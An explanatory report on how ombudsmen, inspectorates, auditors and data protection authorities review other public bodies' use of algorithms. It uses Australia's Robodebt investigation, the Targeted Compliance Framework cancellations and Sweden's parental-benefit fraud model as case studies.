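# Can one government body credibly check another's use of AI?

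## What it means for one public body to check another

Public bodies use software to calculate benefits, flag claims that may be fraudulent and estimate which offenders are likely to reoffend. These algorithmic systems range from fixed rules that programmers write to machine learning, in which a computer works out rules from past data. Courts and parliaments can step in when a system goes wrong, but they look at only a few. Much of the checking falls to ombudsmen, auditors, data protection authorities and similar offices. This is peer-agency review, in which one public body (the reviewer) examines the conduct of another (the reviewed body) that it does not command.

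The weakness of this arrangement is that both bodies belong to the same state, are often funded from the same budget, and sometimes answer to the same minister. In 2017, when Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, a senior official intentionally misled the ombudsman's office, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. A royal commission later concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it helped the scheme's supporters deflect criticism, as reported in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

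Even a reviewer that uncovers wrongdoing may struggle to punish it. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) give several reasons in *When Governments Regulate Governments*. A fine on a public agency falls on the same public that the regulator serves. A regulator's ultimate threat against a company is to close it down, but this is rarely realistic against a public agency. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, could hardly put the Navy out of business. Regulators may also sympathize with agency managers as fellow public servants, and an agency that loses to a regulator can seek help from politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of administrative and court disputes over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption through legislation.

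Konisky and Teodoro tested the argument on American power plants, hospitals and water utilities, where public and private owners do the same work under the same laws. Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act. Public water utilities committed about 14% more health violations and 29% more monitoring violations. Among facilities that broke the air law, the public ones were about 20% less likely to be fined. But the differences in other penalties were small enough to be due to chance, and the difference in compliance with the air law was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included all types of facility.

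Some evidence points the other way. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, suggest that non-financial and institutional pressures may make facility managers respond more strongly to regulators. That possibility matters for algorithms because most of the offices that review them cannot fine anyone and have only those other kinds of pressure.

### Five kinds of reviewer

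Hood and Scott (2000), in *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age*, give three conditions for saying that one public body regulates another. The overseer must try to shape the other body's behaviour, have an official mandate to do so, and stand at arm's length, with no line of command between them. It therefore cannot give the other body daily orders or reassign its staff, as a manager could.

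Five kinds of office do most of this work. An ombudsman investigates complaints about government and normally recommends rather than orders. An inspectorate supervises one sector, such as prisons or schools, often from within the responsible ministry. A data protection authority enforces the law on personal data, against public bodies as well as companies. An audit office examines the government's spending and performance on parliament's behalf. An inspector general is an audit and investigation office inside an American federal agency. National laws vary, but the usual pattern is this:

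| Reviewer | Who appoints it | To whom it reports | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Parliament, or the head of state | Parliament, and the body it investigated | Documents, answers and often entry to premises |
| Inspectorate | Usually the minister or the government | Usually the minister, who may pass the report to parliament | Information and entry, as far as its sector's law provides |
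| Data protection authority | Parliament, government, head of state or an independent body | Parliament, government and the public | Documents, entry, and a change or halt in the use of data |
| Audit office | Usually the head of state, with parliament's involvement | Parliament | Records and explanations |
| Inspector general | The president with the Senate's consent, or the agency head | The agency head and Congress | Agency records, and documents from outside contractors |

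The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set out an international standard for ombudsmen in its *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019). It recommends that a qualified majority of parliament elect the ombudsman, preferably for a single term of at least seven years. Nobody may give the ombudsman instructions, and nobody may cut the office's budget mid-year unless other state institutions' budgets are also cut.

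Australia's federal ombudsman only partly meets this standard. The governor-general appoints the ombudsman for a renewable term of up to seven years, in practice five, according to the Office of the Ombudsman New Zealand's *Australasia & Pacific Ombudsman Region Information Manual 2021* (2021). Removing the ombudsman requires a vote of both houses of parliament, which is strong protection. But the office sits in the Attorney-General's portfolio, though it runs its own investigations.

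Data protection authorities differ from the other four because they can normally give binding orders, which a public body must obey unless they are overturned. Each EU member state has at least one authority to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main law on personal data. A University of Groningen textbook says it does so "in full autonomy". These authorities can also review some plans in advance. Before a high-risk use of personal data, a public body must write a data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks to the people concerned. If it cannot reduce the risk, it must submit the plan to the authority before starting, a step called prior consultation.

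Inspectors general, which Congress created across the federal departments in 1978, sit in the same agency as the officials they investigate. According to Hood and Scott's summary, the political scientist Paul Light concluded in a 1993 study that the politics around these offices favoured catching breaches of rules over judging results. That is a limitation when they check software, because a system can satisfy every procedural rule and still make bad predictions.

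### The ladder of powers

The weakest power one public body can have over another is the power to ask questions. In Australia, an agency faces no sanction for ignoring an ordinary inquiry from the ombudsman, as Fellows explained to parliament in *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024*. Failing to comply with a formal notice, however, is an offence.

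The current text of Australia's *Ombudsman Act 1976* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2025) requires anyone who receives a notice from the ombudsman to hand over even confidential legal advice given to a minister or department, and to answer questions even if the answers are incriminating. If the recipient refuses, the ombudsman can give the minister written reasons and then ask the Federal Court for an order. But the Attorney-General, whose portfolio includes the ombudsman, can remove the ombudsman's right to material by certifying that disclosing it would be against the public interest, for example because it would prejudice security or defence or reveal cabinet deliberations.

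A notice for documents is also limited because the ombudsman has to specify the documents, and nobody can specify a memo they don't suspect exists. Access to premises and systems partly solves this problem. Under amendments that took effect on 15 February 2025 (Australian Public Service Commission, *Enhanced oversight of the APS*), the ombudsman's staff may read and copy an agency's electronic records remotely after written notice. An agency head who does not provide reasonable facilities and assistance commits an offence, unless the access would create an unacceptable security risk. The amendments also require agency heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the ombudsman. The new access covers documents and other records, which is narrower than a right to run the agency's software on test cases.

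The Australian procedure for recommendations and publicity moves in stages. The ombudsman first reports to the department, with a copy to its minister, and may ask what the department intends to do. If the department does not take adequate action within a reasonable time, the ombudsman may write to the prime minister and may then send a report to both houses of parliament. The ombudsman cannot order the department to change anything at any stage.

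The strongest forms of checking are orders and fines. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can issue warnings and reprimands, order an organisation to bring its use of data into line with the law, and restrict that use temporarily or permanently, according to a statement published by the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2018). These powers apply equally to public bodies and companies, but each member state decides whether its authority may fine public bodies. Where a country has ruled out such fines, an authority can forbid a ministry to use certain data but cannot fine it for disobeying.

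A reviewer can have broad access to an agency's work but little power to intervene. Australia's ombudsman, for example, can read an agency's files remotely but cannot stop an automated decision.

### What there is to examine in an algorithmic system

A reviewer can look at an AI system's legal basis, data, code and outputs, and at how staff use it. Each of these requires different powers and people.

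Lawyers can examine the legal basis by reading the statute, any impact assessment, and the agency's internal legal advice. This requires no technical skill, but access to the internal advice may be decisive, since it can show whether officials doubted the system's legality from the start. Checking the data involves asking whether they are accurate and whether the agency had permission to use them. It also involves looking for discrimination, because an innocent-looking item such as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity.

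A system's code contains the rules, weights and cut-off points it actually uses, which may differ from those in the manual. If the system uses machine learning, the reviewer also needs the trained model, because the code that produced it reveals little about what the model learned. Outputs can be the most informative evidence, and a statistician can study them without reading the code. For example, a risk-scoring model gives each person or case a number or category for a predicted risk such as fraud. The reviewer can compare how often the model wrongly flagged men and women, or natives and immigrants, but only if the agency kept the scores and recorded what later happened, and the reviewer is allowed to link those records to sex or immigrant status.

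Reviewers can easily overlook how staff use a model. Agencies often defend a model by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. Whether this protects anyone depends on how often officials depart from the model's score, and a reviewer needs case files, system logs and interviews to find out.

Outsiders can do this kind of work, at least on simple systems. For *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked Dutch ministries to report predictive or prescriptive algorithms that substantially affected government behaviour or decisions about citizens and businesses. The ministries listed 86, of which 29 took decisions automatically. The Court was able to examine all of them and concluded that algorithms were "not a black box" for an independent auditor.

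That conclusion deserves some caution. No more than a tenth of the algorithms were technically sophisticated, and the Court applied its full audit framework to only three. The list came from the ministries, almost none of which kept a complete central register. They also interpreted "algorithm" differently, so the auditors could have missed a system that nobody reported. The Court also warned that outside suppliers often own the data and mechanisms inside the software they sell to government and may want to keep them secret.

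Reviewers are always tempted to stop at the paperwork. Hood and Scott cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who argued that audits often give false assurance because they rely on "controlling the control" instead of direct observation. For example, a reviewer might read an agency's bias policy but never test the model for bias.

### Two tests and six questions

A review is credible if it passes two tests. The reviewer must be able to discover the truth against the wishes of the reviewed body, and something must change because of what the reviewer finds. Three questions bear on discovery:

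1. Independence: can the reviewed body, or its minister, choose the reviewer, remove it, instruct it or cut its money?
2. Access: can the reviewer get documents, data and code without consent, including material it did not know to ask for?
3. Technical skill: does the reviewer have people who can understand and test the system, or must it accept the agency's explanation?

Three more bear on change:

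4. Publicity: can the reviewer publish its findings in full, and soon enough to matter?
5. Consequence: what does it cost the reviewed body to ignore them, whether in law, money or political standing?
6. Follow-up: does the reviewer come back and check the system again, or does it take the agency's word that the problem has gone?

It can be hard for an overseer to be both independent and skilled. Hood and Scott use the term "relational distance" for the social and professional gap between an overseer and those it oversees. The theory is that the smaller this gap, the more informal and sympathetic the overseer will be. China's Imperial Censorate dealt with this by choosing only men without close relatives in the bureaucracy they watched. The opposite view is that former insiders make the best overseers. This dilemma is especially acute for algorithms, because the people who best understand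 an agency's model are usually those who built it, and hiring them for their knowledge brings a reviewer closer to the agency. Hood and Scott found British government offices that combined the two approaches, with an outsider in charge and insiders in lower posts.

The second test counts a change only if the findings helped to cause it, because an agency may drop a system after a critical report for some other reason, such as a court case, a change of government or a failed contract. The test does not require the reviewed body to obey, since reviewers make mistakes and their recommendations are advice that it may legally decline. The Venice Commission's standard includes an enforceable right to demand a response within a reasonable time. Unlike silence, a reasoned public refusal at least lets parliament and the courts judge who was right. The six factors may not matter equally, and ranking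 them requires comparing actual cases.

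## Australia's ombudsman and automated welfare decisions

Robodebt was a scheme for finding people who had under-reported their earnings while on welfare. Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink service, compared the earnings recipients had reported with tax office records. Recipients reported every fortnight, because the law sets the benefit fortnight by fortnight, but the tax office supplied a total for the year. The department's software spread the annual total evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

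If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that their figures were right. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, it demanded repayment, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The demands went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

### How averaging creates a false debt

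Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses his job and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight from January to June. Under a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight. He truthfully reports no earnings since January. His earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
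|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit the average would allow | None claimed | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, more than four-fifths of the benefit he received, although he owes nothing. The law also added a 10% recovery fee unless he had a reasonable excuse for not supplying information. Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and people who move on and off welfare usually don't.

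The method was unlawful for two reasons. Social security law bases payments on what a person earned in a particular fortnight, which an annual average cannot show. The law also put the burden of proof on the government. Terry Carney, a law professor who also decided welfare appeals, argued in AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) that if Centrelink failed to gather enough evidence, there was no debt in law. Robodebt treated a recipient's silence as evidence. In November 2019, in a case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato, the Federal Court made orders accepting that averaged income could not establish her debt. The Ombudsman's office recounted the orders in a 2021 report, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021) reproduced and called "anaemic".

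In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the legislation would not support averaging. The government went ahead without changing the law, as a judge recounts in the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. It ran a pilot in 2015, moved the scheme online in September 2016 and ended it in June 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

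### The 2017 investigation

By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting false debts and the Ombudsman was receiving large numbers of complaints. In January 2017, Human Services paused the scheme to make improvements. The acting ombudsman, Richard Glenn, opened an investigation on the office's own initiative.

The Ombudsman's staff met officials from both departments on 16 January. According to an email that a Human Services official wrote that afternoon, the Ombudsman's staff planned to concentrate on how the scheme worked in practice and were "comfortable with the policy position". This narrowed the inquiry at the start, since the legal defect lay in the policy. The most senior official in the room was Serena Wilson of Social Services. Human Services officials had told her the day before that they used averaging as a "last resort". She later testified that this surprised her, because she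 believed they had accepted her department's objections to it. The royal commission into Robodebt found that she failed to tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice.

That same day, a Social Services official telephoned one of the department's lawyers for new advice. The lawyer later testified that the official had conveyed a need for some legal justification for the practice. On 24 January, the lawyer replied in only a few sentences that the department could use averaging as a last resort, but stressed that the advice was general and took no account of where the income data came from. The royal commission later found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

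On 30 January the Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report and invited comments. One official called this a "great opportunity to effectively co-write the report" in a message to colleagues. He said the Ombudsman's staff were short of time, so they could do "a quick copy and paste" of any wording the department supplied. Three days later another official set the goal of removing "problem areas" from the outline, particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. He also warned against words such as "improve" and "clarify" because they implied that something was wrong with the system.

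Jason McNamara, a senior official, later defended the practice in evidence reported in Pearls and Irritations' *A watchdog without bark or bite*. He said departments normally suggest wording to ombudsmen and auditors, and an independent ombudsman is free to reject it. He was right that reviewers need the reviewed body to correct mistakes in their drafts. But his defence holds only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to tell a correction from an evasion, and the officials' emails show they were counting on a shortage of time.

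#### The requests for legal advice

The decisive exchange began on 19 February, when the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services what authority it had for averaging. The office also requested copies of any legal advice on the subject, "either in the past or in the context of the OCI" (Online Compliance Intervention, the scheme's official name).

A policy official proposed sending only the advice from January 2017. The lawyer who had written it pointed out that the 2014 advice also fell within the request, but the official replied that the Ombudsman was asking only about averaging as a last resort. The lawyer's manager thought the department should follow the plain words of the request. The policy team agreed and drafted a reply enclosing both documents. But the version that reached Wilson on 23 February contained only the 2017 advice, and she approved it with the words "Thanks – fine to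 go."

The Ombudsman's staff found the gap themselves. Human Services had earlier given them a 2015 briefing to ministers, which mentioned that Social Services believed the scheme would need new legislation. On 24 February the staff quoted that passage and asked for the advice behind it.

Social Services sent the 2014 advice on 1 March, with an explanation of why it no longer mattered. According to an early draft of the explanation, it was "unclear" whether Social Services had misunderstood the original proposal or Human Services had changed it. The final version left out this doubt and stated that Human Services had taken the concerns into account and "made adjustments to the process", so no legislation was necessary. The official whose team wrote the draft later testified that he had no personal knowledge of the events it described. Wilson approved the final text after asking for one change,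 replacing "smoothing" with "apportioning".

The royal commission found the explanation false. The scheme that went ahead was essentially the one the lawyers had rejected in 2014. The department withheld the instructions sent to those lawyers, which would have shown this.

#### A draft with doubts and a report without them

The Ombudsman's office therefore had the 2014 advice almost six weeks before it published its report. Its staff still doubted what the department had told them, and a draft included questions about whether the scheme was legal. Glenn left that text out of the final version.

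On 8 March Carney, sitting on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could raise a suspicion of overpayment but could not prove a debt. Human Services lawyers saw no grounds for appeal. When another ruling went against the department later that month, an official warned that leaving it uncontested would "open up Pandora's box". By 19 April the department had counted ten cases in which the tribunal had set aside debts from the online scheme, some because of new evidence. The tribunal heard such cases in private, so when a recipient won, other recipients did not learn why.

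In the report, published on 10 April 2017, the Ombudsman called the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. The A$5,850 debt in the example above is accurate in this sense, because the software has done the arithmetic correctly on the only figure it has, even though the man owes nothing.

The scheme then resumed. The government used the report to defend it, according to The New Daily (2023), and kept raising debts from averages alone until after September 2019. That month the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

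### Why the departments could ignore the requests

The royal commission noted, in a passage quoted by the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee, that the letters of February 2017 were requests under section 8 of the Ombudsman Act, not the formal notices under section 9 that carry a penalty. An official who answered a request incompletely might breach the public service's code of conduct but would face no sanction under the Act.

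On 22 February the Social Services lawyer told the policy team that the Ombudsman had made only an informal request but could still issue a formal notice, which would leave the department very few grounds for withholding anything. The Ombudsman never issued one. The royal commission suggested that the Ombudsman's office had assumed public servants would follow their code of conduct.

A formal notice on 19 February would have made it riskier to withhold the 2014 advice, and could also have covered the lawyers' instructions. But the advice arrived without compulsion within a week of the first incomplete reply, because the Ombudsman's staff had read the ministers' briefing carefully. After that, the main obstacle was the office's reluctance to act on a doubt it already had.

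The Ombudsman Act allows the office to refer legal questions to the tribunal. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Glenn told the royal commission he should have done so. He could also have printed the draft passage and left readers to judge. In his favour, the department's latest legal advice supported averaging, a senior official had vouched for the change in the scheme, and no court had yet ruled on the question. These are reasons for not declaring the scheme unlawful, but they don't explain why the report left out the office's doubts.

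The royal commission similarly found that the Ombudsman had made the scheme look legitimate by leaving some matters out of the report and being vague about others, according to The Canberra Times. This gave people who wanted the scheme to continue "a shield against criticism from advocacy groups, the media and political opponents". The commission therefore concluded that the investigation did more harm than good. Without the investigation, ministers would have had to defend the scheme's legality themselves or produce legal advice supporting it.

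The consequences were serious because the Ombudsman can begin an investigation without a complainant, whereas a court has to wait for someone to sue. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond 'quiet criticism'* (2023) argues that the office's passive approach left Robodebt's victims dependent on the courts. The office did investigate Robodebt twice, but both inquiries drew heavy criticism, as the legal scholar Matthew Groves notes in *The Ombudsman and Robodebt* (2025).

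### The corruption finding

In July 2023 the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, nine years after the events, the anti-corruption commission published its findings. It concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It reached the same conclusion about Mark Withnell of Human Services, who in 2015 had assured Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging, knowing that it would. Wilson's department had therefore been deceived before she misled the Ombudsman. In 2017 she could have told the Ombudsman's staff that Human Services had broken its assurances, but she instead supported its claim that the scheme was lawful.

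The anti-corruption body cleared the other four, including Catherine Halbert, a senior official who had helped prepare the reply of 1 March. The royal commission had found that she misled the Ombudsman. Halbert had taken over responsibility for the subject only weeks before Christmas 2016. She had tried to find out why her department dropped its objection in 2015, but the files contained no explanation, and a colleague she phoned during his holiday said he couldn't remember. When she read the draft reply, she told its author "it is true".

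Her case shows a weakness in reviews that rely on written answers. One official may know that an answer is false while the others who draft, edit and forward it believe it. Even an honest department can give a false account if its records are poor enough. The remedy for both problems is to examine the original documents and question the people who were there.

Neither Wilson nor Withnell faced prosecution. The anti-corruption body makes findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The body can compel witnesses to answer questions, but the key admissions it obtained are not admissible in a criminal trial. It judged the remaining evidence insufficient and did not refer either case to prosecutors. Both officials had already retired from the public service. The consequence for Wilson of misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 was public disgrace,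 which came nine years later, after a change of government and a royal commission.

### New powers from February 2025

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made five recommendations about the Ombudsman. Two of them led to the duty to help the Ombudsman and the direct access to records described in the previous section. The commission modelled the access power on the Auditor-General's. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, had told the commission that auditors could go directly into departments' computer systems, while his office had no legal power to do so. The office could not check whether a department had handed over everything relevant.

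Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus announced the changes in *Action to stop Robodebt happening again* (2025) on 13 February 2025, after Parliament had passed them. They took effect two days later and also apply to investigations that were already under way.

The duty to help goes further than the royal commission asked. It covers preliminary inquiries and follow-up on old recommendations as well as formal investigations. A public servant who breaches it may face discipline under the code of conduct. If the duty had been law in 2017, the policy official would have found it much harder to argue for reading the request narrowly. Groves told the senate committee that the duty could encourage departments to look beyond the literal words of a request and ask, "is there anything more we should draw to their attention?"

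Direct access to computer systems deals with the harder case, in which a department is acting in bad faith. In its explanatory memorandum, the government expected agencies to partition their systems so that the Ombudsman's staff could reach only relevant material. Anderson, the Ombudsman, objected that Robodebt had shown why his office, not the department, must decide what is relevant. If a department could block access to files it considered irrelevant, it could repeat what Social Services did on 23 February 2017. The committee agreed with Anderson and recommended amending the memorandum to say that the power allows his staff to search independently.

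Anderson expected to use remote access only when necessary. Civil Liberties Australia, an advocacy group, called the amendments "piecemeal" because nothing in them guaranteed a tough ombudsman or a department willing to change its mind. Groves replied that they were "a small and sensible step" in a larger set of reforms that included replacing the appeals tribunal. No statute can make an ombudsman willing to use its powers, and the critics' point applies directly to 2017, when the Ombudsman left existing powers unused.

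The royal commission also suggested that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit the technical side and fairness of automated decisions. The 2025 Act did neither. It made records easier to obtain but gave the Ombudsman no specialist role in testing software.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

The next large investigation of automated welfare decisions opened just before the new powers took effect. It concerned the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of penalties for unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks such as job searches and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) set the policy, and Services Australia, called the Department of Human Services until 2019, ran the payments.

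A person who misses tasks without a valid reason collects demerit points and can eventually enter a "penalty zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After a third, the payment stops altogether, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law required an official to reduce or cancel the payment if a person in the penalty zone had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so if there was no excuse, the official also had to decide whether the penalty was appropriate. It might not be, for instance, if someone missed a morning appointment but attended later the same day.

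The computer system stayed as it was. As soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, the software cancelled the payment, and nobody made the second decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024, and that the cancellations were unlawful.

#### How two agencies missed one word

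DEWR believed the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice, so it planned no changes to how it worked. Its policy staff assumed the department's lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording, and never considered its effect on the software.

Services Australia nearly caught the problem. When it saw a draft of the bill in April 2021, it asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met within days. DEWR then wrote that the bill was not meant to change any processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not give the Ombudsman any record of how it had resolved its question.

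Later checks could not find the error either. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, and Services Australia checked whether officials' decisions had support in law and policy. Both agencies assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so a system that cancelled payments automatically passed. Such tests can show that software does what its owners intend, but not that the intention is lawful. To find the error, someone had to compare the cancellation process with the statute. This did not require reading code, which Dutch inspectors did in a case described later.

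In a later technical review, completed in June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte found that the computer system was increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy and legislation. Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of the system's decisions.

#### Who stopped the cancellations

DEWR's outside lawyers first noticed the legal problem in September 2023, while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. After that date, another 45 people lost payments through automated decisions under a different section of the law. DEWR paused those decisions in September.

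DEWR staff first briefed the Ombudsman's office at the end of November 2024, and the department's head wrote to the Ombudsman on 4 December. Two days later the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, raised its own concerns. According to DEWR, Anderson announced the investigation on 4 February 2025. He later widened it, as he explained in his *Public Statement Targeted Compliance Framework Investigation*.

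The Ombudsman did not end the unlawful cancellations, which had stopped seven months before its investigation began. Outside lawyers found the fault, and the department slowly acted on their advice. Fear of another Robodebt may have encouraged the department to act. If so, the royal commission deserves some of the credit, but the Ombudsman's report contains no direct evidence of the department's motives.

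The investigation publicly established how the error had happened and how long DEWR had delayed acting on it. The Ombudsman said bluntly that the department knew enough to act once the draft advice arrived in March 2024, and that it chose to "pass the risk" to job seekers. Anderson formally declared the agencies' actions contrary to law, which his predecessor could also have done in 2017.

However, comparing the two investigations doesn't reliably show how well the reforms work, because Social Services was concealing the legal problem in 2017, whereas DEWR had already admitted its own in 2025. Much of the first report rests on the agencies' written answers. In several places Anderson records that an agency supplied no evidence for a claim, and declines to accept it. This is more sceptical than the 2017 approach, but it doesn't show whether the office could now uncover something a department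 was determined to hide.

DEWR also had much less money at stake than the government had in Robodebt. Four weeks without payment cost each person roughly A$1,400 to A$1,700 at the rates the Ombudsman gives for 2025, or about A$1.5 million for 964 people, which is trivial for a national welfare system. Robodebt was a budget measure to recover money from hundreds of thousands of people, and abandoning it meant repaying what the government had already collected.

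#### The missing protections

Anderson also found a continuing breach of the 2022 legislation, which required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules for digital employment services. The framework had to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. The government had agreed to the requirement to issue it to reassure critics of the bill. More than three years later, in August 2025, the framework still did not exist.

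DEWR had drafted a framework and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023. After the royal commission into another automated welfare scheme reported, DEWR put the work on hold so that the framework would match rules on automated decisions that the Attorney-General's Department was preparing for the whole government. This delayed safeguards on the current scheme. Anderson replied that DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later if necessary. A parliamentary committee had called for the framework in November 2023, before the Ombudsman did, without result.

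#### Two reports and the agencies' replies

The first report, published on 6 August 2025, makes seven recommendations. The most important are that DEWR not resume the cancellations until its systems comply with the law, and that it issue the missing framework. The report also recommends annual legal training, continuing checks on the software and faster correction of errors. DEWR accepted all seven recommendations on the day of publication, in its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025).

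The department had seen the report in advance, as Human Services had in 2017. An internal minute, DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025), gave the head of the department until 21 July to respond to the draft. This time, though, the Ombudsman printed the agencies' formal responses at the back of the report, where readers can compare them with the findings. That is a simple protection against the "copy and paste" of 2017, but it doesn't reveal any changes that an agency obtained informally.

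Compensation was hard to settle, even though the recommendations were accepted. A person whose payment the software cancelled had lost the chance of a lenient decision, and nobody can now say what an official would have decided. Anderson asked the agencies to plan for large-scale remedies, which would be quicker for everyone involved, as well as case-by-case ones. He examined their progress in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published on 9 December, which also covers the government's supervision of the private companies that make many of the earlier decisions about job seekers.

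The ombudsman called the plan for the people affected "vague and incoherent", as quoted in *Vague and incoherent* by the Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR again accepted the recommendations that applied to it and promised to work with Services Australia on those they shared. The Antipoverty Centre and other welfare organisations wanted the government to end all penalties immediately, including temporary payment suspensions. About one million people were still subject to the compulsory tasks.

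## Sweden's benefits agency and the inspectors it contradicted

In 2017 Australia's ombudsman left doubts about Robodebt out of its final report. A year later a Swedish inspectorate tested a fraud model run by the Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) and published an unfavourable result. The agency replied that the test was unsound and kept scoring applicants by machine learning until the summer of 2025.

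The model covered temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay home from work with a sick child. The benefit cost just over six billion kronor a year, according to Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018), and nearly a million people applied for it in 2017. The agency introduced machine learning in 2013 to choose which applications to check. It has never disclosed what information the model used, so outsiders cannot tell what raised a parent's score.

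### What being flagged meant for a parent

The score affected both whether the agency checked a claim and how it treated the parent. Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system* explains that caseworkers reviewed the lower-scoring flagged applications without presuming any crime. The highest-scoring ones went to a control department that deals with suspected criminal intent. Its investigators could search a parent's social media, obtain data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours.

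The agency said that a flag did not automatically lead to an investigation and that anyone entitled to the benefit would receive it. But payment could be late. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, described parents left without money for essentials. The agency did not tell them that an algorithm had flagged them.

Many of the mistakes the agency was looking for may have been innocent. It estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor of this benefit a year, including 800 million to fraud. To produce such estimates, caseworkers checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without establishing intent, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. That definition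 classed almost a quarter of the faulty applications as fraud, while a threshold of four days would have classed just over 6% that way. The agency refused to explain why it chose two days, saying that an explanation would help fraudsters.

### The inspectorate's test

The Inspectorate for Social Security (ISF) is under the social affairs ministry. It studies how the benefits system works as a whole and cannot impose sanctions or issue rules, according to a 2022 ISF presentation. But it could get data that the benefits agency refused to give anyone else.

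For its 2018 study, the inspectorate obtained the outcomes of 6,129 investigations from the previous year. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The inspectorate needed the random cases because investigators find mistakes only where they look. It could not have told from the flagged cases alone whether a group made more mistakes or was checked more often. The inspectorate could also break the data down by sex, income, education, birth abroad and foreign background (being born abroad or having two parents born abroad).

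The inspectorate compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with that group's share of the mistakes the model had found. If women made half of all mistakes, for example, they should account for about half of those the model found. The inspectorate concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment".

### What the agency objected to

The agency published a reply rejecting the finding. It said it was unclear whether the inspectorate had used "accepted ways of testing equal treatment".

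It had a point, because researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, and some are incompatible. Two of the most common compare groups by precision or by false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged people who made a mistake. The false positive rate is the share of people without a mistake whom the model flags. In the invented numbers below, a model treats two groups equally by the first measure and unequally by the second.

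| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who apply | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Parents who make a mistake | 200 | 200 |
| Parents the model flags | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged parents with a mistake | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged parents without a mistake | 80 | 40 |
| Precision | 80 of 160 = 50% | 40 of 80 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 = 10% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A parent in group A who has done nothing wrong is twice as likely to be investigated as one in group B. An agency that cares about using its investigators well would still see no problem, because it would look at precision, and half the flags are right in both groups.

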